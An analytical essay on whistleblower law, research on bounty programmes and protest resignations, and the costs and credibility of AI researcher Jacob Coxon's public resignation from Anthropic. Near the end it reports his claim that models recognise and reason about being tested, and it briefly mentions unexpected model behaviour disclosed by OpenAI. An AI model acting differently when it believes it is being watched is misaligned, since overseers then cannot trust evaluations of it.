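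But the directive only protects reports about breaches of EU law, and not every risky decision is a breach. The AI Act brings some of these decisions under the directive because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so carelessness that is legal in the United States may be a violation in Europe. This could help a researcher in a lab's Paris office, but probably not one in San Francisco.

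| Law | Status | What an employee may report | To whom | Protects a public letter about legal but risky conduct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's older labour law | In force | Violations of any law | Government agencies, the company | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Violations of SB 53; for some safety staff, also catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | No |
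| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed by late August 2026 | Includes substantial and specific dangers, even legal ones | Congress, Justice Department, managers | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | In force | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities, sometimes the public | Usually not |

A safety researcher leaving a Californian lab could send her warning to the state attorney general before she resigns and publishes it. If the danger met SB 53's definition, the law would protect that report but not a newspaper essay that repeated it. Filing the report would take little effort, and it would show that she had tried a route that would not make her famous. Outsiders will seldom know whether a researcher did this unless she tells them.

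## What research on rewarded whistleblowing and resignation in protest shows

In some fields, American law provides payments to employees who report their employers. Critics of public resignations assume that people make less reliable accusations when they expect a reward. Economists have tested this assumption by studying these payments, though mostly in fraud cases.

### How the bounties work

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863 because suppliers were cheating the Union Army. The act lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the federal government and keep part of the money recovered. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) describes the procedure. The whistleblower files the suit in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate without alerting the company. The department usually takes about two years to decide whether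 to join the suit, and it joins roughly a quarter of the time. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of the recovery, or 25 to 30 percent if she pursued it without the department.

The court may dismiss a whistleblower's case if they discuss it publicly while it is secret. The act also bars suits over frauds that are already public. A whistleblower who wants the money therefore has to avoid publicity, at least at first.

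The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has run a bounty programme since 2011. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, it pays people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful action with penalties above $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects. By autumn 2018 it had awarded $326 million to 59 people, an average of $5.5 million each, according to Crowell & Moring's *SEC Whistleblower Office Reports Record Numbers for FY2018*.

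JD Supra's *Another Record Breaking Year for the SEC Whistleblower Program* reports that the SEC had received more than 28,000 tips by then. That is about 475 for every person it paid. Some of the unpaid tips were still under investigation, and others may have been accurate but led to small penalties or none.

### Whether money brings worse reports

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news items on each case to find out who had exposed it. Someone other than the company's management or board had exposed 152 of the cases. Employees exposed 17 percent of those, more than any other group, while the SEC exposed 7 percent.

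To test whether money motivates whistleblowers, Dyck and colleagues compared healthcare with other industries. The government pays many healthcare bills, so employees who expose fraud there can often claim a bounty. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41 percent) but only 19 of the 135 frauds in other industries (14 percent). The gap remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry. Healthcare may differ in other ways, and 17 cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that bounties lead more employees to come forward.

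Legal protection seems to have done less. In 2002 Congress strengthened protection for employees who report fraud at listed companies. Employees exposed 18 percent of the frauds before the change and 13 percent after it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Dyck and colleagues suggest that a secure job is a small reward for someone whose coworkers shun her.

Dyck and colleagues also looked for signs that bounties encourage baseless complaints. They started with 501 shareholder lawsuits and screened out the weak ones, mainly those that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums. According to a 2009 draft, they removed 13 of 30 healthcare suits (43 percent) and 272 of 471 others (58 percent). They conclude that money helps expose fraud without increasing frivolous suits.

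That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. A gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in eight. Shareholders and their lawyers filed these suits, not employees, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether employees exaggerate for money.

Dey and colleagues have a better test because they examined 5,138 suits that whistleblowers themselves filed under the False Claims Act between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals courts made such suits more lucrative in their regions. In 1994, one court stopped the government from vetoing settlements in cases it had declined to join. In 2002, another let whistleblowers claim more than they had asked for in their first complaint, and in 2007, a third allowed penalties far larger than the damage. They compared the courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere, before and after the ruling.

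Whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more suits where the rewards had risen. The Justice Department investigated these suits 36.5 percent longer on average, which suggests that it found the information worth pursuing. The share of suits that the department joined rose by about 3 percentage points, as did the share that companies settled. Employees were no less likely than before to have raised the problem inside the company first.

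Suppose a court used to receive 100 suits a year, and 25 of them settled. After changes of that size, it would receive 107, and 30 would settle. Failed suits would rise only from 75 to 77, so most of the extra suits would be good ones.

But a settlement does not prove that the accusation was true. A company facing larger penalties may settle a weak case to avoid the risk of losing, and the 1994 ruling made it easier to settle. The rulings could therefore have increased settlements without improving the suits. The longer investigations are harder to explain this way.

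Most suits brought under reward programs fail. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), an earlier version of the research, reported that only 30 percent of suits ended in a settlement, which raised the concern that bounties trigger many meritless allegations. The later paper is more favourable because it measures whether suits got worse when rewards rose, and they did not. But every court in the study already offered a reward, so the results show what happens when a large reward grows, not how accurate suits would be without one.

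*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) examines how useful whistleblowers are to the authorities. Its data cover 1,133 cases that American authorities brought between 1978 and 2012, of which 145 involved whistleblowers (Call, Martin and colleagues, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, 2015). Companies paid an estimated $30.5 million when there was a whistleblower and $8.7 million when there was not, and prison sentences averaged 42 months instead of 22.5 (ASU News, *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties*, 2017).

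In the 2015 version, the estimated difference in company penalties was $77 million, more than three times as much. A few enormous penalties can sway such estimates, and the economists advise caution. The study also offers little evidence about false reports, because it includes only cases in which the authorities took action. The SEC's bounties began only in 2011, so most of these whistleblowers could not have been hoping for one.

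Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021) argue in *Myths and numbers on whistleblower rewards* that much of what has been said in the European debate over rewards, including by important public institutions, has no empirical support or contradicts independent research. Opponents in that debate often say that rewards encourage false accusations. In a separate survey, *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers*, Spagnolo and Nyreröd call the evidence on reward programmes "rather encouraging". That seems fair for the average quality of reports, since none of these studies finds that larger rewards made reports worse, although investigators still have to sort through a great many that lead nowhere.

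### What whistleblowers lose and gain

Dyck and colleagues found 27 cases in which employees exposed fraud. In ten, the employees concealed their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or lost much of their responsibility. Some had to change industry or move to another town.

Five of the 17 sued for a bounty. By the time of the study, three had received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, after waiting five to ten years. Without a bounty, it was hard to make money from whistleblowing. A former trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried to bet against its shares, but stopped when he realised he was breaking insider-trading rules. He then offered his information to an investor who bets on falling prices, to a newspaper and to the government, and got nothing from any of them. A law firm gave him a small consulting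 contract.

Fame also brought little benefit, except to journalists. Dyck et al. compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 colleagues in similar jobs. A year later, none of the 17 had moved to a lesser job, compared with 12 percent of the others, and a somewhat larger share had been promoted. Journalists build careers on such stories, but the employees who supply the facts usually have to look for work in the industry they have embarrassed. Someone who leaves an AI lab and explains why in a national newspaper is partly in both positions, and can benefit from the story as a journalist would if they go on to write or campaign for a living.

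The whistleblowers whom Dey and colleagues studied did better than those 17 employees. Of 897 who had first complained inside the company, 37 percent said they were fired and about 20 percent reported no retaliation. Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find new work. Of these, 52 percent moved to a job as good as their old one or better, 10 percent took a worse job, and 21 percent became self-employed. People whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile.

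The economists also matched 86 of the whistleblowers with colleagues of similar age and position at the same companies. They could not see anyone's pay, so they used the typical income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. By that measure, the whistleblowers' incomes were up to 8.6 percent lower for as long as ten years, a loss of about $6,500 a year. The whistleblowers were no more likely than their colleagues to divorce.

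Dey and colleagues compared that loss with an expected reward of $140,000. They multiplied the chance of a settlement (18.5 percent) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and by the whistleblower's share (20 percent). That reward would cover a $6,500 annual loss for more than two decades, but it is an average across all whistleblowers. On the same figures, about four in five get nothing, and the rest receive an average of $760,000 after a wait of about four years. So the programme compensates whistleblowers as a group, but most of them end up poorer.

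People who sue for a bounty may have other reasons for speaking out. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 26 whistleblowers, 22 of whom had worked for the company they accused. Nearly all of those insiders had first tried to fix the problem internally, and few had intended to sue, according to Dey and colleagues. People who sued for money have an obvious reason to say this, but the other study's finding on internal complaints fits their account.

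### Why verification matters

A bounty attracts honest witnesses more than liars because the government pays it only if an investigation confirms the accusation. Suppose the bounty is $1 million, accusing an employer costs anyone $300,000 in lost earnings and stress, and the government confirms 60 percent of true accusations and 5 percent of invented ones. On average, an honest witness would gain $300,000 ($600,000 minus the $300,000 cost), while a liar would lose $250,000 ($50,000 minus the same cost).

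The bounty would have to exceed $6 million for lying to be profitable. If the government also caught half of all liars and fined them $1 million each, that threshold would rise to $16 million. But if an audience gave every accuser something worth $1 million on the day of the accusation, the witness and the liar would each gain $700,000.

*A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati, 2016) analyses how large a reward should be when whistleblowers suffer personally for reporting and some might lie. Greater personal harm calls for more compensation, but more compensation also tempts more people to make false reports, so the best reward does not simply rise with the harm. Givati finds that paying whistleblowers is better than hiring more investigators when the risk of a false report is small.

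His later paper *Of snitches and riches* (2018) finds, less intuitively, that the government may need to offer a larger reward when false reports are more likely to succeed. A possible reason is that companies gain less from obeying the law if false reports can get them convicted anyway. The government then needs more true reports to preserve their incentive to obey.

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, by Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, includes the role of courts in its model of reward programmes. In the model, a programme succeeds only if rewards, punishments for lying and standards of proof are in balance. Where retaliation is severe, the government has to offer larger rewards and punish false reports more harshly. The programmes are not workable where courts often make mistakes or liars face only mild penalties.

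### Applause comes before the facts

Public exits happen under roughly the conditions in which that model predicts failure. No authority rules on most of the accusations, and the penalties for exaggerating are usually mild.

| | Bounty under the False Claims Act | Applause for a public exit |
|---|---|---|
| What earns it | Evidence that a company defrauded the government | A criticism or warning that an audience welcomes |
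| Who decides | Investigators, a court, or the company by settling | Readers, journalists, donors and employers |
| When it comes | About four years after filing, on average | Within hours or days |
| Publicity | Forbidden while the suit is secret | Usually necessary |
| If the accusation is wrong | Usually no payment | The leaver may keep the attention |

The good record of bounties is therefore a poor defence of public exits. It shows that people can report accurately when they expect a reward and somebody checks their claims. Critics cannot use the same research to show that money corrupts testimony either, because it mostly did not do so in these studies.

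The contrast is less sharp for some rewards. A reporter may check a former employee's story before printing it, and a foundation considering a grant can spend months asking former colleagues about the applicant. Public praise is also worth far less than the largest bounties. SEC awards averaged $5.5 million, and nothing suggests that anyone has personally received that much for denouncing an AI lab.

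How closely a resignation resembles a rewarded whistleblower report depends mostly on what the person resigning says. An investigator could check David Robinson's account of the training run that continued after an alarm, but not Jacob Coxon's forecast of catastrophe. Neither man would have received a reward under the False Claims Act, because neither accused his employer of defrauding the government.

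Whistleblowers in False Claims Act suits also differ from lab researchers. Most of the employees in these suits held ordinary jobs, and the average whistleblower lived in a neighbourhood with a typical income of about $75,000. Frontier lab staff earn many times that, so a bounty that would change a hospital clerk's life might be less than a researcher earns in a year. Fraud witnesses also usually accuse the company while they still work there and can be fired, whereas lab researchers who resign publicly have already decided to leave.

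### Officials who resign in protest

Senior officials who resign over a policy resemble AI researchers who leave in protest in ways that fraud witnesses do not. Both give up a desirable job, explain themselves in public, and often object to something legal. No authority pays them for speaking out, and it may take years to learn whether they were right.

The classic American study, Weisband and Franck's *Resignation in protest* (1975), found that senior American officials rarely made their objections public when they resigned, and that those who did seldom returned to comparable office. Their reputation for breaking ranks made later presidents reluctant to appoint them.

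A British minister who resigns normally stays in Parliament, with a salary, a platform and colleagues who may one day want a new leader, whereas an American cabinet member has no seat in Congress and becomes a private citizen. Resigning over policy is therefore a familiar part of British politics. According to The Independent, most of the cabinet ministers who quit did so on a point of principle or because they no longer agreed with the government.

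Some ministers who resigned in protest did very well afterwards. Lord Stanley was one of four ministers who left the cabinet in 1834 in a dispute over church funds in Ireland. He later joined the opposing party and became prime minister three times, according to History of Parliament's *Cabinet resignations* (2016). His former opponents had welcomed him, much as critics say the labs' opponents welcome researchers who leave. But he first became prime minister 18 years after he resigned, so he could hardly have counted on that when he left.

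In July 2022 Rishi Sunak was the second of 62 people to resign from Boris Johnson's government, and he became prime minister before the end of the year. Walker nevertheless writes in *Boris Johnson* that people who resign from government put their political careers at risk. Sunak's success doesn't contradict this, since only one or two of the 62 could hope to replace Johnson. The later resignations were weaker evidence of willingness to take that risk than the first few, because once a leader is clearly falling, an ambitious minister may lose more by staying.

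Britain's civil servants have no seats in Parliament, and they tend to stay when ministers ignore them. This suggests that the difference lies in what people can fall back on rather than in national character. The Institute for Government's *Absent resignations* gives the example of Sir Terry Burns, who stayed at the Treasury for a year after it was clear that the chancellor, Gordon Brown, would disregard his views on financial regulation. He received a peerage when he eventually left.

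An American official thus gives up more by protesting than a British minister does, which makes the protest stronger evidence of conviction, though the public hears fewer such protests. A researcher with friends and possible employers in the safety community is closer to the British minister, while one who knows nobody outside the lab is closer to the American official. The comparison doesn't extend to pay, because ministers give up a modest salary along with a good deal of power, while many lab researchers give up a fortune.

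## Weighing one case: Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had friends in the safety community when he left Anthropic, but he did not announce a job in that community. He had joined the company too recently to own any vested shares, so he was not the rich early employee that critics of public exits often have in mind.

### Three years inside the labs

Much of the public information about Coxon's life comes from a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which ChinaTechNews.com's *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026) retells. He was 27 when he resigned. At school in Oxford he read *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a rogue AI could threaten humanity's existence. He won a silver and a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, then studied mathematics at Cambridge. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, as he was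 graduating, and its abilities astonished him.

He joined London's rationalist community, which values rigorous reasoning, and lived at Newspeak House, a shared home and event venue. He traded commodities for a while, using statistical models of energy prices. An acquaintance remembered him constantly weighing one career against another.

He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to AI research, and specialised in pretraining. He noticed when members of the safety team began to leave but was not alarmed at first. He assumed governments would work together to slow the technology down if they had to. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, partly because he thought it was more open about the risks.

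In July OpenAI disclosed the intrusion into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic soon reported similar incidents. In late August a METR report showed that the Hugging Face intrusion was worse than first understood, which shocked Coxon. He raised his concerns with his bosses and briefly considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom he knew from OpenAI, urged him to resign during a walk across the Berkeley campus.

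### The thread and the days that followed

On Tuesday 8 September, Coxon told his colleagues on Slack that he feared human extinction unless the world coordinated. He then posted his thread to an X account with fewer than a hundred followers. Kokotajlo and others in the safety community shared it within minutes.

The thread reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Mills reports more than 115 million views.

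The next day Coxon spoke to Mills, to *Time* for Booth's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), and to the television host Anderson Cooper. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) covered the Cooper interview. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns that day and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Ough reports that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action.

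Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired Coxon's courage but called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. President Trump said a capable president was a sufficient guardrail, and China dismissed the concerns as fearmongering.

A week after the thread, *Time* published Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026), whose summary credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. On 17 September, after OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, Coxon appeared on PBS News in *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). PBS introduced him as a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI and named no new employer. Nine days is too short to show whether the attention would lead to paid work.

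### What he gave up

Coxon told Mills that he had worked at Anthropic for four months, two months short of the six that new employees must wait before any of their shares vest. If his grant followed the common four-year schedule, only an eighth of it would have vested in November, and the rest over the next three and a half years.

Mills gives no value for the shares, but it can be roughly estimated from Anthropic's average spending on staff, which is about $107,000 a month per employee, including share awards. If three-quarters of that was shares, six months' worth came to about $480,000 when granted. A pretraining researcher may well have received more than average, and any rise in the share price would increase the total.

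Resigning in September rather than November cost Coxon roughly half a million dollars, plus two months' salary. He could have stayed until his first shares vested and then posted the same thread. They would have vested shortly before Anthropic's listing on 19 November, and staff could sell up to a tenth of their stock that day. Coxon couldn't have known the date or the price, but he knew the company was preparing to list.

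Goertzel suspects that Coxon timed his resignation for the greatest effect. If so, he gave up money to resign at a better moment, as someone who cared about the warning might. Someone who mainly wanted fame could have made the same choice, but only if he expected a much larger audience in September than in November.

The loss is larger if Coxon would otherwise have stayed for the full four years. At Anthropic's average spending per employee, he would have received about $4.7 million in pay and shares over the remaining 44 months. He also forfeited about $320,000 of shares for the months he had already worked. A nonprofit salary of $150,000 a year would replace $550,000 of this over the same 44 months, leaving a loss of nearly $4.5 million. However, few people can be sure they will stay in a job for four years.

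He kept his OpenAI shares, which could matter more to his finances than the shares he lost. In an invented example, OpenAI grants a researcher $1 million of shares early in 2024, when investors valued the company at about $80 billion. He leaves in May 2026 with a little over half of them vested. At the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the vested shares could be worth up to $6 million, though new shares issued since the grant would reduce this. Losing $480,000 would leave someone with $6 million in shares about 7 percent poorer than he would otherwise have been, while someone with no savings would lose nearly everything.

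The OpenAI shares also weaken his answer to people who call the warnings marketing, since he could still gain if OpenAI's valuation rose. Yet he also accused OpenAI of irresponsibility and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. In the invented example, a ban that halved OpenAI's value would cost the researcher $3 million. If he thought his thread made such a ban one percentage point more likely, speaking out would cost him an expected $30,000.

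Coxon would have forfeited his Anthropic shares even if he had left quietly, but he was attacked only because he spoke publicly. Lambert writes that many factions in AI made him a scapegoat, using personal details and the metadata of his X account. An account with so few followers probably looked odd to people who already suspected a campaign. Elon Musk's "psy op" remark about the wider reaction encouraged the same suspicion.

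Some hostility towards people who warn about AI comes from organised campaigns. The newsletter Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project connected an account called "Doomers are dumb" to Build American AI, an advocacy group allied with an industry-funded political committee. The newsletter does not link that account to the attacks on Coxon.

### What he could expect in return

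Coxon had a small following, so he probably could not have counted on an enormous audience, but he was not relying on his followers. With the *Wall Street Journal* exclusive arranged and perhaps some advocacy groups alerted, he could expect national newspaper coverage, some posts by well-known people in the safety community, and perhaps a few television interviews.

Earlier exits were the best guide to how far the story would spread. Mrinank Sharma's letter had drawn at most several million views in February. Joe Benton, who had been on the British mathematics team with Coxon, was an even closer precedent. According to ChinaTechNews.com, Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in August and warned on X that humanity might not survive the companies' race to build machines smarter than any human. Obsolete writes that Coxon's message reached people as nothing had before, so Benton's warning, only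 weeks earlier, must have reached far fewer.

Coxon told the *Journal* that the reaction exceeded anything he had prepared for. He had an interest in saying so, but Lambert independently concluded that nobody involved foresaw it. At the made-up rates used earlier for leavers' followings, an audience of that size might bring a writer $200,000 a year from a paid newsletter. If Coxon had given himself a one-in-fifty chance of reaching that audience when he decided to resign, his expected income from it would have been $4,000 a year.

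A new career is a more plausible reward. Goertzel noted that Coxon hoped to do public work like that of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo had raised several million dollars for it and encouraged him to leave, so Coxon had reason to expect to find such work. But a salary of $150,000 is about an eighth of what Anthropic spent per employee in a year. He might also have found such a job after a quiet exit, since he already knew Kokotajlo.

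| Gain or loss | What Coxon or others have reported | Would a quiet exit have brought it too? | Could he expect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | He forfeited all of them, two months before the first would have vested | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI shares | He kept them | Yes | Probably |
| Personal attacks | Critics used personal details and account metadata | No | In part |
| Audience | More than 115 million views | No | Only a small fraction |
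| National television | Interviews from the day after the thread | No | Some |
| Work in public communication | A stated hope, with no job announced by 17 September | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Coxon knew in advance that he would lose his shares, but he had little reason to expect the attention that made up most of his gain. On these facts, resigning publicly was a poor way for him to make money. It could still have appealed to someone who cared much more about being heard than about being rich, and an estimate of his finances can't rule that out.

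### Disputed facts about his past and his helpers

Critics have pointed to a scholarship as evidence that Coxon belonged to the effective altruism movement before he worked at a lab. Goertzel reports that Coxon received $20,159 in 2022 from a programme for people working on the long-term future. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, funded the programme. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates nonprofits, based that figure on the foundation's filings. Goertzel calls the exact amount "online gossip", because records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. He is confident only that the programme existed and gave away millions.

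Even if the figure is right, the scholarship can't have been payment for a resignation four years later. The amount is less than Anthropic spent on an average employee in a week. But the scholarship would suggest that Coxon already took the long-term risks of AI seriously a year before he joined OpenAI.

Goertzel also notes that Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in 2021, and that the house had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. This is weaker evidence, because a fellow may not share the views of the house's donors. Coxon has said that he identifies with rationalist thinking but rejects some common rationalist practices, such as veganism and polyamory. The rationalist and effective altruist movements overlap a good deal, especially in their concern about AI, but they are different.

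Will DePue, who worked with Coxon at OpenAI, described him to the *Journal* as a "normal researcher" who understood the risks as most of his colleagues did and was never the loudest critic. This is some evidence against Goertzel's theory that Coxon was a committed "doomer" who had joined the labs to change them from within. Someone with that plan might have hidden his views, but he would have had little reason to spend three years making models more capable.

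Accounts of how long Coxon worked at Anthropic range from six weeks to four months, according to Goertzel. Four months is much more likely, because Coxon gave that figure to Mills and it fits both his move in May and his claim that he was two months short of the six-month mark.

Besides affecting his shares, Coxon's start date bears on whether he planned to resign. If he joined in May, the incidents that he says changed his mind had not yet happened. OpenAI had disclosed the most serious one by late July, so if he joined then, resigning six weeks later would look much more like a plan. Anthropic could settle the matter by confirming the date.

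Coxon's use of professional help is harder to judge. On Fox News he denied working with third parties. Pirate Wires, an online publication about technology and politics, reported in September 2026 that the communications firm DEY. had worked for him. Both statements could be true if he hired the firm after the interview, when many journalists were contacting him, or if he thought the question was about campaign groups. If the firm had already helped him plan the thread, his denial was at best misleading.

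Hiring a publicist would not in itself show that Coxon was insincere, since people with a real warning also want it heard. If he paid the firm himself, its fee was another cost of speaking out. If a campaign group or donor paid, he received something of value, and his exit was more coordinated than he suggested. A misleading denial would hurt his credibility more than the publicity work itself, because he was asking people to trust his account of private conversations.

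The newsletter Obsolete rejects the idea of a manufactured campaign, arguing that nobody can get 100 million views in a day by faking grassroots support. If that were possible, it argues, the AI industry would have a much better image. The industry's allies have tried to buy attention. Lorenz reported in May that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to spread Build American AI's message about China.

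That is a good argument against the claim that money explains the thread's reach. But organisers could still have helped it find its first few thousand readers, and strangers could then have spread it because it frightened or angered them. Kokotajlo's part is better documented. He shared the thread, and he had earlier encouraged Coxon to resign, so observers should not count the two men's exits as independent judgements.

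### What the resignation is evidence of

Coxon's resignation is fairly strong evidence that he believes what he wrote. He gave up shares he could have started to collect if he had waited two months, and he had no prospect of a reward anywhere near as large. The evidence would be weaker if his OpenAI shares had already made him rich.

Several of his later remarks also support his sincerity because they made his story less dramatic. He told Mills that "the word doom is kind of silly" and that the labs' fear of China sometimes seemed excessive. According to TMZ, he said people don't need to worry about AI wiping out the world yet. He also rejects the label of whistleblower and says he only repeated in public what researchers already say in private. These remarks are weaker evidence than the money, though, because a calm manner can also win over an audience.

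Coxon's testimony about Anthropic's conduct is more favorable to the company than his thread suggests. The thread says that neither lab is acting responsibly, but he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models. His accusation is therefore that racing is itself irresponsible, which readers can judge without knowing what he saw inside the company.

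The admission is credible because it weakened his case, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic is careful. Coxon spent only four months there, working on pretraining, and may not have been in a position to see a safety team overruled or a test cut short. His admission also does not cover OpenAI, where he spent most of his three years.

Coxon's resignation lent the most support to his claim that senior people inside the labs are frightened in private. At first readers had only his word for this, and the shares he had forfeited made it more believable. After Evan Hubinger and others at Anthropic backed him in public, outsiders no longer had to rely on that sacrifice as evidence.

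Benton's support is weaker evidence than it first appears. If he had quit in August, he no longer had a job to lose, and he was an old teammate who had left with a similar warning. Lambert is a more independent witness because he disagrees with Coxon about extinction. He writes that a substantial group of frontier lab employees, though perhaps not a majority, hold views like Coxon's.

The resignation is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill everyone, but one piece of evidence Coxon gives for that forecast is easier to check because researchers elsewhere can test it. He told Mills that models know when researchers are testing them and think about it, and that this is now "just a daily fact" of working with them.

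### Facts that would change the assessment

The papers for Coxon's share grants would show how much he gave up. If his Anthropic grant was several times the average, the first instalment alone could have been worth millions. But his OpenAI records might show that he sold several million dollars' worth of shares in the company's October 2025 share sale, which would have made his later loss much easier to bear.

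His messages from the weeks before 8 September would show what he expected. ChinaTechNews.com's account of the walk with Kokotajlo mentions no offer of work or money. A promised job at a nonprofit would change the balance only a little, because it would replace only a small part of his lab pay. A donor's promise to compensate him for his lost shares would remove most of the financial cost, and with it much of the reason to treat his resignation as a costly signal. Messages to the *Journal* or to advocacy groups might also show how large an audience he hoped for.

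What Coxon told friends while he was at OpenAI would help decide between Goertzel's account and his own. If he was already saying in 2024 that he meant to resign publicly when the moment was right, the incidents of summer 2026 probably affected the timing of his resignation but didn't cause it. If he was still defending the labs in the spring of 2026, then something he learned in the following months changed his mind, and his exit would be better evidence about the labs.

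His earnings from 2027 on will attract more attention than any of these records, but they will show what he got from leaving rather than what he expected to get. They will matter more for judging the next researcher who resigns publicly, because that person will know how things turned out for Coxon.

None of these facts would make the resignation evidence of misconduct at Anthropic. That would require a record of a specific failure, such as a safety test that managers cut short to meet a launch date.
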